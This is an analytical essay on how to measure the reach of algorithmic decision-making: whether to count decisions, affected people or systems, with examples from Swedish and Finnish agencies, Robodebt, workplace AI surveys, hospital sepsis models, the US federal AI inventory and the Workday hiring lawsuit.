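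None of these decisions would appear in a count of decisions made by AI. Riksrevisionen found that the Swedish agencies used no AI to make them, and Finnish Customs applies rules that people wrote in advance. The Finnish Tax Administration says that AI can never make a decision there independently, but it estimates that without its rule-based automation it would need about 2,000 more full-time staff, at a cost of at least €110 million a year. A register limited to AI could be accurate and still omit software that settles more than a hundred million cases a year.

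### Approvals, refusals and effort

A single share can also hide which kinds of decision software makes. The Swedish parental benefit software made 56% of all decisions in 2019 but none of the refusals, even partial ones, because staff decide any claim it can't approve. Finnish Customs also automates almost only outcomes that the customer asked for. The invented bank's software made 40% of all decisions, but 87% of the refusals and none of the approvals. For someone worried about computers turning people down, software's share of refusals is the more useful figure, and it would rank the bank far above either authority.

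The share of decisions made by software also differs from the share of work it does. Försäkringskassan's *När välfärden blir digital* (2026) explains that agencies mostly automate cases in which the applicant plainly meets every condition, and send unusual or complicated ones to staff. In 2019, Sweden's tax agency processed nine in ten returns without human help, but it still used the equivalent of 340 full-time staff to deal with form-filling errors and comments people had added to their returns. Software at the Social Insurance Agency decides about 99% of claims for dental support, whereas staff handle all applications for long-term sickness compensation, which supports people whose ability to work is permanently reduced. A count of decisions gives a dental claim and a sickness compensation application equal weight.

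People who count decisions can report approvals separately from refusals, and dental claims separately from sickness compensation, and the figures will still add up to the total. A count of systems cannot be broken down in the same way, because one system may both approve and refuse claims.

### The missing denominator

A more serious difficulty is that the denominator often omits decisions people make on their own. Software logs its decisions automatically, so a count based on logs will overstate software's share.

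Even the Swedish figures are uncertain. The agencies estimated their total decisions for the auditors because they don't normally compile them. The tax agency doesn't regularly track how many returns its staff handle, and it worked out the share for 2015, 2018 and 2019 only because the auditors asked. The 82% also covers only agencies that already automate decisions. The auditors looked into about 70 agencies that they thought might do so and asked 20 of them. Fourteen said they did, and 13 completed the survey. Including local government and the agencies that don't automate decisions would lower the percentage by an unknown amount.

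Official statistics sometimes leave out automated decisions. The Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) pays most child benefit automatically, but its case statistics cover only the cases that drop out of that process for handling. Software decides about 30% of those cases, so the automated share of all child benefit is much higher than 30%. When the agency changed its housing supplement software in early 2025, the number of incoming cases rose, partly because the statistics began to include recalculations and withdrawals that had always been automated. The agency acknowledges that it has no settled definition of its degree of automation.

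The choice of which cases to count as decisions can affect the automated share more than any gap in the records. The agency needs a claimant's qualifying income to calculate several benefits. In about 85% of all decisions on that income, software determines that nothing needs to change. Software can decide about 20% of the remaining cases, which need investigation. The automated share is therefore roughly 88% if "no change" counts as a decision and 20% if it doesn't.

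The objection is weaker for benefits, taxes and permits. The authority has to tell the applicant the result, so a human decision normally leaves a file, even if nobody has counted the files. The Swedish auditors got a usable estimate of the total by asking. The objection is much stronger in hiring or renting, where there may be no file at all.

### The signature problem

The other objection is that records may attribute a decision to the official who signed it when a score had already settled the matter. If many officials work this way, counting decisions by who signed them will greatly overstate how many were made by people. The SCHUFA ruling deals with this in law by looking at how strongly the lender relies on the score, but someone still has to establish how much it does.

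The Swedish auditors had to make a similar judgement three years before the Court did. The Swedish Council for Higher Education has an automated process that prepares decisions for universities, which formally make them. The auditors counted the process because they considered it equivalent to a decision process. That was probably sensible, but it was a judgement about one agency, and nobody could make it for every bank and welfare office in a country without looking at actual cases.

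### Opening the files

Auditing a random sample of cases could help with both objections. An auditor would sample from a list of incoming cases, such as applications, claims or tax returns, because that list doesn't depend on who later decided them. For each sampled case, the auditor would record which scores or rules played a part, what else the official consulted, and whether the outcome followed the software's recommendation. Multiplying the share of sampled cases in each category by the number of incoming cases gives estimated totals, including human decisions that nobody had counted.

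The sample doesn't have to be large. If *p* is the share in the sample and *n* the number of files, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 400 files and a share near one half, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. The size of the caseload hardly affects this, so 400 files would give about the same precision for the 13.7 million Finnish customs decisions as for the 353,000 Swedish learner's permits. But a simple random sample of 400 customs decisions would contain only about nine that the authority classes as human. An auditor who wanted to study those would need to sample them separately and weight the results.

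If each file takes an hour to read, 400 files take one person about ten weeks. Doing this at all 13 Swedish agencies would take one person about three years, a small fraction of the 340 staff-years that the tax agency alone spent on form errors and comments in 2019. Having two people read every file, to check that they classify cases the same way, would double the staff time.

Auditing hiring decisions would cost more, because the auditor would first have to create the files. One way is to choose employers at random and pay them to keep every application for one vacancy, with a note of how each was handled. Employers who agree may behave differently from those who refuse, and some will take more care than usual because they know someone will check. Counting decisions also intrudes on privacy in a way that a register does not, because someone has to read about applicants' health or debts.

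Reading files would only partly solve the signature problem. Suppose officials refused 98 of 100 people with low scores. They may have been following the score, or they may have looked at the same missed payments as the software and reached the same conclusion. A reader can't always tell which from the files, particularly if officials write down little more than the result. Riksrevisionen found that even the automated part of the process sometimes lacked clear and readable documentation.

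A better test is to remove the score. The auditor could take 200 closed cases in which officials had refused applicants with low scores, strip out the score and any mention of it, and give the cases to other officials to decide again. If they refused 190, the score probably made little difference. If they refused only 120, it may have determined up to 40% of the refusals. The true share could be lower, because officials also disagree with one another when no software is involved. The auditor would therefore need a second group who could see the score, to measure how much disagreement is normal. The test would take up the time of trained staff, and the bank or agency would have to be willing to reopen refusals that turned out to be wrong.

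None of this would show whether the decisions were correct. In *Digitalisering och AI för korrekta utbetalningar från välfärdssystemen* (2019), Delegationen för korrekta utbetalningar från välfärdssystemen, a Swedish government commission on benefit payments, attributed about three in four wrongly paid kronor to incorrect information, and just under 5% of wrong payments to bad assessments or decisions. A file can look in order even when it is based on a false statement. Finding such errors would mean checking with employers, landlords or claimants, which would take much longer than an hour per case.

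Some authorities could start with little extra work. Finnish Customs already gives staff some of the cases that are suitable for automation, choosing some at random and others because they look risky. If the officials recorded whether they would have reached the same result as the software, the random cases would give a running estimate of how often a person would have decided differently. The estimate would have to exclude the cases chosen for risk, since they aren't representative of the rest.

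## The case for counting affected people

An agency could make a thousand wrongful refusals by refusing a thousand people once each or by refusing the same ten people a hundred times each. A count of decisions gives the same total either way. But the agency would owe apologies and back payments to a thousand people in the first case and to ten in the second, and each of the ten would probably be far worse off.

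The main reason to count affected people is that they hold rights and suffer harm. Under the GDPR, for example, a person has the same protection against solely automated decisions whether a bank scores them once or every week.

A count of people is also hard to inflate. Splitting the invented bank's fraud check in three increased the number of steps but not the number of applicants. Running the check again every night would add thousands of exposures but no people. The count also stays the same whether a register lists the bank's software as one system or five.

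Counting people also avoids much of the trouble with unrecorded human decisions, because the total needed is the population, which statistical offices already count. A researcher can estimate the share of people affected by surveying a random sample, without access to any company's logs. But people can only report what they know about. A warehouse worker usually knows that software sets the rota, but a rejected job applicant may not know that an employer used a score, so surveys will probably understate algorithmic involvement in hiring and lending.

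### Four meanings of "affected"

TechTonic Justice is a US group that campaigns for people with low incomes. Its report *Inescapable AI*, by De Liban (2024), gives three examples from public benefits. A Medicaid enrolment system put 4 million people in Texas at risk of losing their health insurance. Arkansas used software to cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people whose conditions had not improved. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

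The Texas figure is the number of people who might have lost something, while the Michigan figure is the number whom the state wrongly accused, so the Texas case was not necessarily a hundred times worse. Texas did not publish the number of people who wrongly lost their insurance, which would be smaller than 4,000,000, perhaps by a lot.

A made-up city that uses a fraud score for housing benefit shows how far apart such figures can be.

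| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Eligible for the benefit, so the software could process them | 100,000 |
| Claimed the benefit, so the software scored them | 60,000 |
| Lost payments after a high score | 3,000 |
| Lost payments they were entitled to | 900 |

A newspaper could call any of these figures the number of people "affected by the algorithm", although the largest is 111 times the smallest. Here, "affected people" means the 60,000 whom the software scored. They include 57,000 who kept their payments, many of whom may have been glad of a quick answer.

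The other figures have their uses. A legislator drafting a right to be told about the software would want to know that the right could cover 100,000 people. The appeals office should prepare for up to 3,000, and the treasury may have to compensate 900. California's fraud screening produced a similar spread, though those figures were for claims rather than people.

The largest figures are also the easiest to obtain, and they tend to be published first. The city could estimate the eligible population from income statistics and count the people it scored from its logs, but somebody has to investigate all 3,000 cases to find the 900.

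Even the fourth group leaves out some people whom the city treats badly. If the software overpays someone and the city demands the money back two years later, that person has a grievance, although the original decision was in their favour.

### Ninety-two million Americans

*Inescapable AI* is mainly an attempt to count people on a national scale. TechTonic Justice estimates that essentially all 92 million low-income people in the US states "have some basic aspect of their lives decided by AI". It defines low income as less than twice the federal poverty line. Its definition of AI includes automation "of any level of technical sophistication", so it is close to algorithmic involvement in the sense used here. A fixed eligibility rule like those Swedish agencies run would count as AI under this definition.

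The estimate draws on figures for twelve areas of life.

| Area | Low-income people, in millions |
|---|---|
| Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) | 73 |
| SNAP (help with buying food) | 42 |
| Housing | 39.8 |
| Employment | 32.4 |
| Private health insurance | 30.6 |
| Medicare Advantage (private plans within the public scheme for older and disabled people) | 16.5 |
| Schools | 13.25 |
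| Social Security disability benefits | 10.6 |
| Language services | 5 |
| Domestic violence | 2 |
| Unemployment insurance | 1.1 |
| Child welfare | 0.07 |
| Sum | 266 |

The sum is nearly three times the number of people because the average low-income person appears in 2.9 of the twelve areas. The number of exposures would be higher still, because each area's figure counts a person once, even if they go through several algorithmic processes in that area. Someone on Medicaid, for example, might go through an eligibility check and later a review of whether the insurer will pay for an operation.

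If all twelve groups fall within the 92 million, they include between 73 million different people, the size of the largest group, and 92 million. The claim of "essentially all" requires a figure near the top of that range, which is quite plausible. If membership in each group were independent of the others, about 1.6% of the 92 million, or only 1.4 million people, would be in none of them. But the groups are related. People on Medicaid are more likely than others to receive SNAP, which raises the number of people in no group, while few people on Medicaid also have private insurance, which lowers it.

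The figures for each area are more doubtful than the total derived from them. Most appear to count people enrolled in a programme or covered by a policy. The 73 million and 42 million are close to total enrolment in Medicaid and SNAP, and The Nation's *We All Hate AI* says TechTonic Justice's figure for disability benefits, nearly 14 million, is the number of Americans who receive them.

Enrolment is a reasonable proxy for the number of people affected where everyone enrolled has to pass through the software. If a state uses software to decide who is eligible for Medicaid, everyone on Medicaid there has received an algorithmically involved decision. Enrolment is a much worse proxy for the two kinds of private insurance, where TechTonic Justice is concerned with prior authorisation, the insurer's review of a treatment before agreeing to pay for it. An algorithm had nothing to assess for a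 healthy person who requested no such treatment all year. Similarly, a tenant who has stayed in the same flat for ten years has not gone through a landlord's background check recently. The disability figure also covers planned uses of AI.

Some of the groups also include people outside the 92 million. About 13.8 million people receive the disability benefits, of whom TechTonic Justice classes 10.6 million as low-income. Using the larger figure would raise the sum to nearly 270 million. The employment figure counts low-wage workers, some of whom may fall outside the low-income population because they live with a well-paid partner. Some states also extend Medicaid to children whose families are above the income line.

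The estimate is still good evidence that people with low incomes deal with institutions that use algorithms in many parts of their lives. But it mostly measures how many people the software could process, and it is probably too high as a count of those it did process in any one year. It is also not a count of people harmed, and De Liban accepts that the decisions "may not be universally negative".

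### Counting each person once

A count of people resists inflation only if whoever does the counting can tell when the same person appears twice. The EU's rule that online platforms count each monthly user only once tests this. The law calls these users "active recipients", and the largest platforms must report how many they have in each member state.

For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported 47 million active recipients in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, tried to account for the difference. They added 8.5 million enterprises to the residents, since a recipient can be a company, and then 2 million foreign tourists a month. YouTube's figure was still 1.65 times the total of 28.5 million.

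Google, which owns YouTube, complained in its report that the European Commission had not given precise guidance. It wrote that the number of active recipients should generally not exceed the number of residents and enterprises combined, but its own Dutch figure exceeds that limit. It also blamed overcounting on privacy protections that make it hard to follow one person across several devices. Trujillo and colleagues point out that this is an odd explanation for figures that refer to signed-in users. Some people have several accounts, which may explain part of the excess.

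This matters beyond YouTube because the platform had favourable conditions for counting people. It had a legal duty, a written rule against double counting and users who log in. A government combining the records of landlords, insurers and employers would have none of these advantages unless the records all used a common identification number for each person, which many people would consider more intrusive than the algorithms.

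Active recipients also aren't necessarily affected people, because someone who watches a single video counts as active even if YouTube has never removed anything they posted.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme produced several totals for what looks like the same event. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpayments from welfare recipients going back to the 2010-11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), in which the country's financial regulator, APRA, summarises the public inquiry's final report. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's annual income evenly across the year.

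Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while she was claiming. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 of earnings across the year's 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. These 13 wrong assessments produce one debt, which the department bills to one person.

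The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recorded that the government persisted with the scheme until November 2019, when it announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly by averaging.

Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* cites the Royal Commission's figure of "400,000-plus" debts. *Accountability and justice*, a report calling for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 Australians, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. When the Royal Commission reported, the government referred to "more than 500,000 victims" in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal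 Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

One person can have several debts, so there must be at least as many debts as debtors. If the "400,000-plus" debts numbered fewer than 433,000, one of the two figures would have to be wrong, but the phrase is too vague to tell. The 500,000 may include people who weren't debtors, such as those who received a letter and showed that they owed nothing. The difference between 433,000 and 381,000 is about 52,000 people who had a debt that the government apparently never chased.

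Robodebt is unusual in that the people who received a bad outcome were nearly the same group as the people the government wronged. Some debtors may have been overpaid, but averaging their income could not show this, and the government gave up all the debts that relied on averaging. A full count of affected people would also have to include those whose income the department checked without raising a debt, but that number is harder to find.

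Afterwards, officials needed a list of the debts to cancel and a list of the people to repay.

### Firms and workers

Surveys of AI at work show how much a result can change depending on whether one counts institutions or people. They are evidence only about the choice of unit, not about how many people algorithmic decisions affect, because an employee who drafts emails with a chatbot is not the subject of a decision.

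The latest results of the Census Bureau's survey of US businesses show that 25.0% were using AI (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). The share had been 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Yet 53% of US employees told the polling company Gallup in August 2026 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

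Part of the gap comes from the size of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but provide only 27% of jobs, while those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and provide 56% of jobs. Large firms also use AI more. In October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with between 21% and 24% in each of the size groups below 50, according to figures in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). A count of firms therefore gives most of its weight to small businesses, each of which employs few people.

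Weighting one survey in two ways shows how much the choice of unit changes the result. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raised this to 32%. Both figures come from the same firms' answers, so the 14-point difference is due entirely to the unit.

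Allen also reports a November 2025 survey of business executives, in which firms that had adopted AI employed about 78% of the workforce. That is 60 points above the Census Bureau's figure of 18% of firms. Weighting the Census figure by employment closes only 14 of those points, leaving a gap of 46 between two figures that use the same unit. The executives answered a different question, they may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, and they may feel pressure to sound up to date. Allen judged that differences in units and samples were probably the biggest reason for the gaps between surveys, but for this pair at least, the unit seems to account for only about a quarter of the gap.

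*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), another survey of executives, similarly found that 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia actively used AI. That is nearly three times the Census Bureau's figure, though both are nominally shares of firms.

The latest figures, 25% of firms and 53% of employees, differ by 28 points. If weighting by employment still raised the Census figure by the same proportion, firms using AI would now employ about 44% of workers. Not everyone at those firms uses AI, so the share of workers who do should be below 44%, but Gallup's figure is higher. Counting workers instead of firms therefore explains at most about 19 of the 28 points, and at least 9 come from differences in the questions or in who answered them. This calculation is rough, but the Census survey probably misses some of the AI use that employees report.

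Counting only frequent users in Gallup's results can also shrink the gap between the shares of workers and firms using AI. Only 32% of employees used AI at least a few times a week, and 16% used it daily. A headline writer could therefore put the share of workers well above or well below the share of firms without changing the unit counted.

The Census Bureau has changed its wording too. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share that answered yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026. Some of that rise was real growth, but most of it probably came from the new question. In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI", and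 nobody yet knows how that has affected the answers.

Gallup confuses employees with organisations when reporting one of its results. It found that 49% of employees work for an organisation that, as far as they know, has integrated AI, but on its website it describes this as 49% of US organisations. The share of organisations is almost certainly much lower, because large employers have most of the workers and use AI more.

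### Software as the manager

Surveys of algorithmic management are closer to the subject because they cover software that helps make decisions about workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of more than 6,000 managers. It reports that an average of 79% of firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate their staff, compared with 90% in the United States and 40% in Japan.

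Workers report much lower figures. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) found that software automatically sets the working hours of 24% of EU workers and allocates the tasks of 21%. The centre regards these as the most common forms of algorithmic management.

Most of the 55-point gap between the OECD's 79% and the Joint Research Centre's 24% comes from the OECD's broader definition rather than from counting firms instead of workers. The OECD's list of 15 tools includes software that merely tracks working time, which the centre treats as digital monitoring and reports separately. When the centre combined the two categories, 39% of workers had neither, so about 60% had at least one. Widening the definition thus accounts for about 36 of the 55 points, and the OECD itself attributes its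 high figures to its broad definition. The remaining 19 points reflect both the unit, since a firm counts even if it uses a tool on only a few of its staff, and other differences, such as the OECD's smaller set of countries and the fact that managers may know about tools their staff have never noticed.

Two surveys can disagree even when both count workers. In Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 10% of European workers reported that a computer program determines "to a large or some extent" when they have to work, compared with the 24% in the Joint Research Centre's survey whose hours are set automatically.

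### When everyone is affected

The most serious problem with counting people is saturation. If all 92 million low-income Americans are already affected, the count would stay at 92 million even if the country also handed decisions about parole, school places and custody over to software.

The count slows down long before it reaches that limit. Suppose exposures fell on people at random, and let *m* be the average number per person. The share of people with at least one exposure would then be

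1 − *e*⁻ᵐ

where *e* is about 2.718.

| Average exposures per person | Share of people with at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 6 | 99.8% |

If exposures fell on people at random, doubling the average number per person from 0.5 to 1 would add 24 percentage points to the share of people affected, but doubling it from 3 to 6 would add fewer than 5. Real exposures cluster on some people, such as those who claim several benefits, so the share would rise more slowly at first but still flatten out.

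In May 2026, 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI for their jobs, but it accounted for only 6.3% of working hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). If every worker used it for five minutes a week, the share of workers using it would be 100%, and would stay at 100% even if they later used it for days at a time.

Defenders of counting people can reply that researchers should also report exposures per person, a number with no upper limit. Trujillo and colleagues calculated a similar rate for social media. In the second half of 2025, Pinterest filed about two statements of reasons per active recipient in the EU, twice TikTok's rate. Pinterest's rate in the database's early data was about 0.5. Part of that rise may be due to the two periods differing in length, but a count of people with at least one removed post could have changed much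 less.

The reply works, but exposures per person divides a count of processing by a count of people, so splitting one fraud check into three would inflate it. Counting areas of life instead, as TechTonic Justice does, prevents this, because Medicaid counts once however many tools a state uses to run it. The result then depends on how the areas are listed. TechTonic Justice has three separate entries for health insurance, and merging them would lower the average.

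An average also hides how exposures are spread. If ten people have three exposures each, the average is three, and it is still three if one of them has all thirty. A count of affected people shows the difference, because it is ten in the first case and one in the second.

It is better to count people at several levels of exposure, as the Joint Research Centre has done for European workers. About 60% were under some digital monitoring or algorithmic management, but only 2% were under all four main types the Centre identified, which cover monitoring of movements and activity, and direction and evaluation by software. The 2% has much more room to grow than the 60%, which may be near its ceiling. The smaller group also matters more because its working conditions are generally worse. The full study, *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez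 Vazquez, Fernandez Macias et al., 2025), found more stress and less autonomy in this group, but no significant link between some lighter combinations of these practices and working conditions.

Each level is still a number of people, so processing the same worker more often with the same kind of tool does not change it. But the levels require a rule for when two exposures count as different. The Joint Research Centre could rely on a fixed list of practices within one job. The rule is harder to write for a whole society, because an applicant screened by one vendor's software at five employers could be counted as having had five exposures or only one.

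## Whether one vendor's model in many institutions is one system or many

When 200 employers screen applicants with the same hiring model, a register could list one system or 200. In the invented country, listing 200 instead of one was enough to raise hiring's share of the total from 2% to 80%.

People who would list the model once do so because one vendor controls it. If the vendor ships a faulty update, all 200 employers using the model could be turning away the wrong applicants within a day. Listing 200 systems would make this look like 200 separate mistakes, and an inspector might visit every employer looking for a fault that the vendor could fix. It would also make the country's hiring look far more varied than it is.

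People who would list the model 200 times, once for each employer, want the count to reflect its reach. A single entry gives a model that screens a million applications the same weight as an agency tool that processes 200 claims. It also leaves out the employers, each of which chose to buy the software and can stop using it on its own. If one employer rejects everyone with a low grade and another never looks at the grades, a fault in the model greatly affects the first employer's applicants and hardly affects the second's.

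The two groups can agree on every fact about the software and still count it differently, because they use different criteria for when two things are the same.

### Four tests of sameness

Suppose two hospitals get their electronic patient records from the same company, and both buy that company's software for warning staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To judge whether the hospitals are using one system or two, we would need to compare at least the code and weights, the version, the settings, and what staff do with the output.

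Weights are numbers a model has learned from past cases that determine how much each fact about a patient adds to the score. If both hospitals run identical weight files, a patient would get the same score at either one. This is the easiest test to apply because a computer can compare the files. But if the vendor had retrained the model on Southside's patients, the same patient could get a different score there, so a shared brand name isn't enough to count the two sets of weights as one model.

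Different versions of a model are harder to count. If Northside installs an update in March and Southside waits until September, a strict reading of this test counts one model in February, two over the summer and one again in October, although nobody has bought or withdrawn anything. It makes more sense to count successive versions as one model while the same company controls the updates, and to record the version number alongside. An update should count as a new model only when it is really a replacement, as when a vendor trains a new model on different data and keeps the old name.

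The hospitals may also choose different settings. If Northside's software alerts staff at a score of 50 and Southside's at 70, a patient who scores 60 triggers an alert only at Northside. Even with the same threshold, Northside might require a nurse to see the patient within fifteen minutes, while Southside might show the alert on a screen that staff check when they have time.

Code and version depend on the vendor, so they determine the number of models, while settings and use depend on the hospital, so they determine the number of deployments. Northside and Southside have one model and two deployments between them. A register that published both numbers would address most of the complaints on each side.

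Equal accuracy is a poor test of whether two hospitals are using the same system, because identical software can perform very differently on different patients. Suppose that at both hospitals, with the same threshold, the model correctly flags 80% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. Because Southside treats sicker patients, more of whom have sepsis, a larger share of its alerts will be correct.

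| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 800 |
| False alarms | 980 | 900 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 14% | 47% |

Nearly half of Southside's alerts are correct, compared with about one in seven of Northside's. In practice the 80% and the 10% would probably vary too, since hospitals differ in the illnesses they treat and in how promptly staff record a patient's condition. An inspector could therefore examine the weights once for both hospitals but would have to measure accuracy separately at each.

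### Hospitals and their records vendors

Many real hospitals are in a similar position. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, according to the US health department's technology policy office (ASTP, 2025). The most common use was predicting risks for inpatients. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* gives a sepsis algorithm as an example of this use.

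*Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance*, a trade summary of the same findings, reports that 80% of hospitals used models from their records vendor, 52% used models from other companies and 50% used models they had built themselves. These are presumably shares of the hospitals that used predictive AI, since only 71% of all hospitals used any. The 80% would then be about 57% of all hospitals. Many hospitals mix their sources, since at least 32% of those with predictive AI must have had models from both their records vendor and another company.

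Much of this software probably depends on one company. ASTP found that 90% of hospitals with the market-leading records vendor used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals with other vendors. That vendor supplied 1,197 of the 2,080 hospitals in the 2024 sample, so its customers made up about 70% of the hospitals with predictive AI. Some may not have run the vendor's own models, and they may have adopted AI for reasons unrelated to the vendor, such as having more money. But a change to one of the vendor's models could plausibly reach hundreds of hospitals.

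The survey can't show how many different models those hospitals were running. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asked separately whether each hospital used models from its records vendor, from other developers or from its own staff. A hospital with one model from its vendor and a hospital with thirty would both answer yes. Two hospitals with the same vendor might be running the same sepsis model, or one might be using a model to predict sepsis and the other a model to predict missed appointments.

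It is also unclear where one deployment ends and another begins. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital groups used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. In a group of ten, head office might set one threshold and one alert procedure for every hospital, or it might let each hospital choose its own. It seems reasonable to count one deployment in the first case and ten in the second, but a researcher who counted hospitals would get ten both times. In the same survey, three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one entity was accountable for evaluating their predictive AI, which suggests that deployments can be hard to separate.

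The survey asked hospitals what proportion of their models they had evaluated for accuracy, for bias and after introduction, using data from their own hospital or group. ASTP found that most hospitals had carried out each kind of evaluation on at least some models, but fewer had done so for most or all of them. Some hospitals must therefore be relying on results from elsewhere. If Northside relied on Southside's results, its staff would expect nearly half the alerts to be correct, but about six in seven would be false alarms.

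### Two entries, two entries and none

The US federal inventory does not consistently count shared software as one system or as many. PATTERN, the reoffending score, has two entries, one from each of the offices that classified it differently. Das and colleagues also found two entries titled "Thomson Reuters CLEAR", a product that investigators use to search records. One is from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, and the other is from the US National Central Bureau, which connects American police with Interpol. Microsoft Copilot has no entries for individual uses, although 37 agencies named it in the separate file on commercial AI.

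The inventory's entries match neither a count of products, which would list each of these once, nor a count of deployments, which would list PATTERN and CLEAR at least twice each and Copilot at least 37 times.

The term "use case" is also loose enough that an official could defend counting Copilot either once per agency or once per task at each agency. The separate file covers 20 common tasks. If each of the 37 agencies had instead filed one entry for Copilot, the inventory's total of 3,611 would have risen by 1%. If each had filed one entry for every task on the list, it would have risen by 740, or 20%.

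Moving these tools to a separate file also changed what agencies had to reveal about them. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39.0% in 2024 to 86.7% in 2025. Das and colleagues attribute part of this rise to the switch to one answer per agency. The file has no questions about what data staff put into Copilot or who checks the results. Most of this work probably isn't algorithmic involvement in the sense used here, since summarising a policy report doesn't decide anything about a person. But if an official asks the same product for a recommendation on an asylum claim and relies on it, the product is helping to decide a case, and the file wouldn't show the difference.

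The Federal Bureau of Prisons, which holds the prisoners, left its entry for PATTERN out of the high-impact category, while the Office of Justice Programs, which mainly awards grants and supports research, included its own. Different uses of one model could justify different classifications, but one would expect these two to be reversed. Agencies had marked both entries as affecting people's rights the year before.

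A single department's inventory can list some products separately and group others together. The Department of Veterans Affairs has one entry for the Vivid iq, an ultrasound machine, and another for the Vivid E80, E90 and E95. The department reported the same output for both entries in 2025, but classified only the Vivid iq as high-impact and gave no reason for the difference.

Under the permanent identifiers that Das and colleagues recommend, the two bureaus that use CLEAR would presumably each receive a separate identifier, with nothing to show that they use the same product. The inventory would need a second identifier for the model and its version. Pharmacies already use one code for the medicine and another number for each prescription, so a manufacturer can recall a faulty batch, and many prescriptions for one medicine are not counted as many medicines.

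The inventory would also need to record what staff do with the output. The 2024 questionnaire included a question on whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, and the answer was no for more than 60% of entries. The budget office dropped that question in 2025, so readers can no longer use the answers to tell whether two offices with the same software rely on it in the same way.

### One policy or thousands of jobs

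Derek Mobley's lawsuit required a court to take a position on what counts as the same system, because the answer affects who can sue together. US law lets people bring an age discrimination claim jointly only if they are "similarly situated". In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that applicants to many different employers met this condition for the time being, because Mobley had substantially alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI recommendation system.

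Workday's objections match the four tests fairly closely. It said that customers may "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features, which is an argument about settings and use. Lin replied that the group already excluded anyone whose employer had left the AI features off. She did not think the weight each employer gave to the recommendations mattered at this stage. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which an applicant can show without proving that they would have got the job if the software had not been used.

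In the argument about weights, each side's factual claims partly undermine its own position. Mobley alleged that some of the algorithms learn only from a company's existing employees. If so, each employer might have its own weights, and the applicants would have faced many models. Workday argued that such a tool's effect would vary with each employer's workforce. But it disputes that it trains its AI on information about those workforces, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). If Workday is right, the employers are more likely to share weights.

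Lin did not need to resolve this. She wrote that in nearly every large case of this kind, some parts of an organisation show a stronger effect than others, and some show none. She cited an earlier case about promotions at Costco, in which Costco's expert wanted to examine each region separately. The court preferred a nationwide analysis, partly because Costco managed its promotion practices centrally. On this reasoning, differences between employers don't prevent a joint claim if one shared practice produces an overall disadvantage. Lin also said Workday could later present evidence that its system does not operate in a unified way.

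A dispute about versions soon followed. In April 2024, more than a year after Mobley sued, Workday bought HiredScore. Its Spotlight feature measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and its Fetch feature finds current employees or past applicants who might suit the vacancy. PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* reports that Workday called HiredScore "a separate product" on a separate platform. Spotlight uses factors such as location, education and years of experience, whereas Candidate Skills Match mainly compares skills.

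In July 2025 Lin included applicants whom HiredScore's features had scored or ranked. DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site, quotes her as writing that changes to Workday's AI features over time did not put newer ones "outside of the scope of the unified policy". She left any material differences between the scoring algorithms to be considered at a later stage.

Workday's argument is stronger for counting models. If different companies built Candidate Skills Match and HiredScore's features from different training data, as Workday says, they are not versions of one model. Lin's broader unit makes sense for deciding who should be told about a lawsuit, because people who aren't told could lose the chance to join. But a register that used that unit would give a vendor one entry however many unrelated models it bought and added to its platform.

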